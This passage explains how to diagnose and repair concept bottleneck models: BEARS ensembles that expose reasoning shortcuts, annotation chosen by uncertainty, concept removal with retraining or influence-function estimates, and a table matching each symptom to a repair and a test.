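BEARS, a 2024 method that their overview explains, trains several concept extractors and averages their predictions. All must predict the labels correctly, but an extra loss term encourages them to use different concepts. In an ensemble of a correct extractor and Swap, one outputs (1, 0) for a lone red light and the other outputs (0, 1), so the average gives each combination a probability of 0.5. Both combinations mean "stop", so the car stops with certainty, while the display shows uncertainty about the reason. On an empty road, both extractors output (0, 0), so there is no uncertainty.

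A single extractor that predicts each concept separately can't express this, for the same reason as with fur and scales. If it gave both hazards a probability of 0.5, there would be a 25% chance of "go" at a red light. (NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids both this problem and the ensemble by filling in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the ones before.)

Annotators can use this uncertainty to choose which scenes to label. Four maps fit both driving rules, and they disagree only about the red light in scenes with a pedestrian. An ensemble that contained all four would be certain about everything else. Annotators could therefore skip empty roads and lone red lights and label only scenes with a pedestrian, both with and without a red light. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing annotations this way works better than using the uncertainty of an ordinary predictor, which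 is often uninformative.

Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough in practice, but each extractor is a separate network to train. An ensemble can also reduce accuracy where it isn't needed. On the shortcut-free addition task, the ensemble that Bortolotti and colleagues tested predicted labels less accurately than the single model it was built from. If the extractors disagree about a concept, either the labels don't determine it or training fell short. But if they all find the same shortcut, they agree on a wrong concept and the method gives no warning.

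### Removing a concept

Sometimes a concept, such as "dog" in a model that recognises beds, means what its name says and still shouldn't influence the label. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a two-step procedure for this. An expert inspects the concepts and removes the unwanted ones, and retraining then aligns the model's reasoning with that choice. The procedure is meant especially for models that discover their concepts automatically, which often pick up irrelevant ones.

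Deleting a concept without retraining can leave the label predictor badly adjusted. Suppose a model predicts "bed" when at least two of pillow, blanket and dog are present. Deleting "dog" makes it miss every bed that has a pillow but no blanket. Retraining can fix this by lowering the threshold to one. But if the concept list still contains "dog lead" and the training photographs haven't changed, retraining can also lead the model to use "dog lead" in place of "dog", so the expert has to inspect the new weights too.

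Retraining a large model after every deletion is slow. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead estimates the result using influence functions, which approximate how a trained model's parameters would change if part of its training data were different. Deleting a concept changes the size of the model, which the approximation can't handle directly. The method therefore sets the deleted concept's parameters to zero, estimates the change in the others, and then removes the zeroed parameters. Because the result is an estimate, a builder should compare it with a full retraining at least once.

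Deleting concepts doesn't correct a concept that has the wrong meaning. If the "red light" extractor relies on brake lights, deleting a separate "brake lights" concept doesn't change how the extractor works. "Red light" itself can't be deleted either, because a fixed driving rule needs it.

### Matching the repair to the fault

The final test must use a sample that was not used in the repair. Images that an ensemble selected for annotation are unsuitable because they come from the scenes where the model's predictions were least certain. A builder who tries several repairs should choose the best using one annotated set and report its result on another. The test should also repeat the measurement that revealed the fault, since a repair can improve one score and leave the concept as wrong as before.

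| Symptom | Repair to try | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts merged or exchanged under a fixed rule | Separate image regions; then a second task, prototypes, or annotation of the scenes still in doubt | Count the fitting maps again, then compare concepts by name in a confusion matrix |
| Few concept values in use | Contrastive learning, together with some annotated examples | Concept F1 as well as collapse |
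| Good concepts, wrong labels on new combinations | A hand-written rule, or training examples of the missing combinations | Label predictor on the true concept values of those combinations |
| Concept correct only in its usual surroundings | Annotated images in which the two come apart | Accuracy on such images, and masking |
| Concepts lost while learning new tasks | Concept rehearsal with some annotations | Concept accuracy on the old tasks |
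| Extractor and label predictor share a private code | More weight on concept supervision; multi-head training helps less | Swapped parts, then concept accuracy |
| Concept values carry extra information | Hard concepts with independent training, or an information penalty | Leakage scores, and label accuracy without the leak |
| True corrections make labels worse | Intervention losses, if the label predictor is learned | Likely single corrections and pairs, including the worst images |
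| A correct concept that shouldn't affect the label | Removal and retraining | New weights, and label accuracy where the concept is absent |
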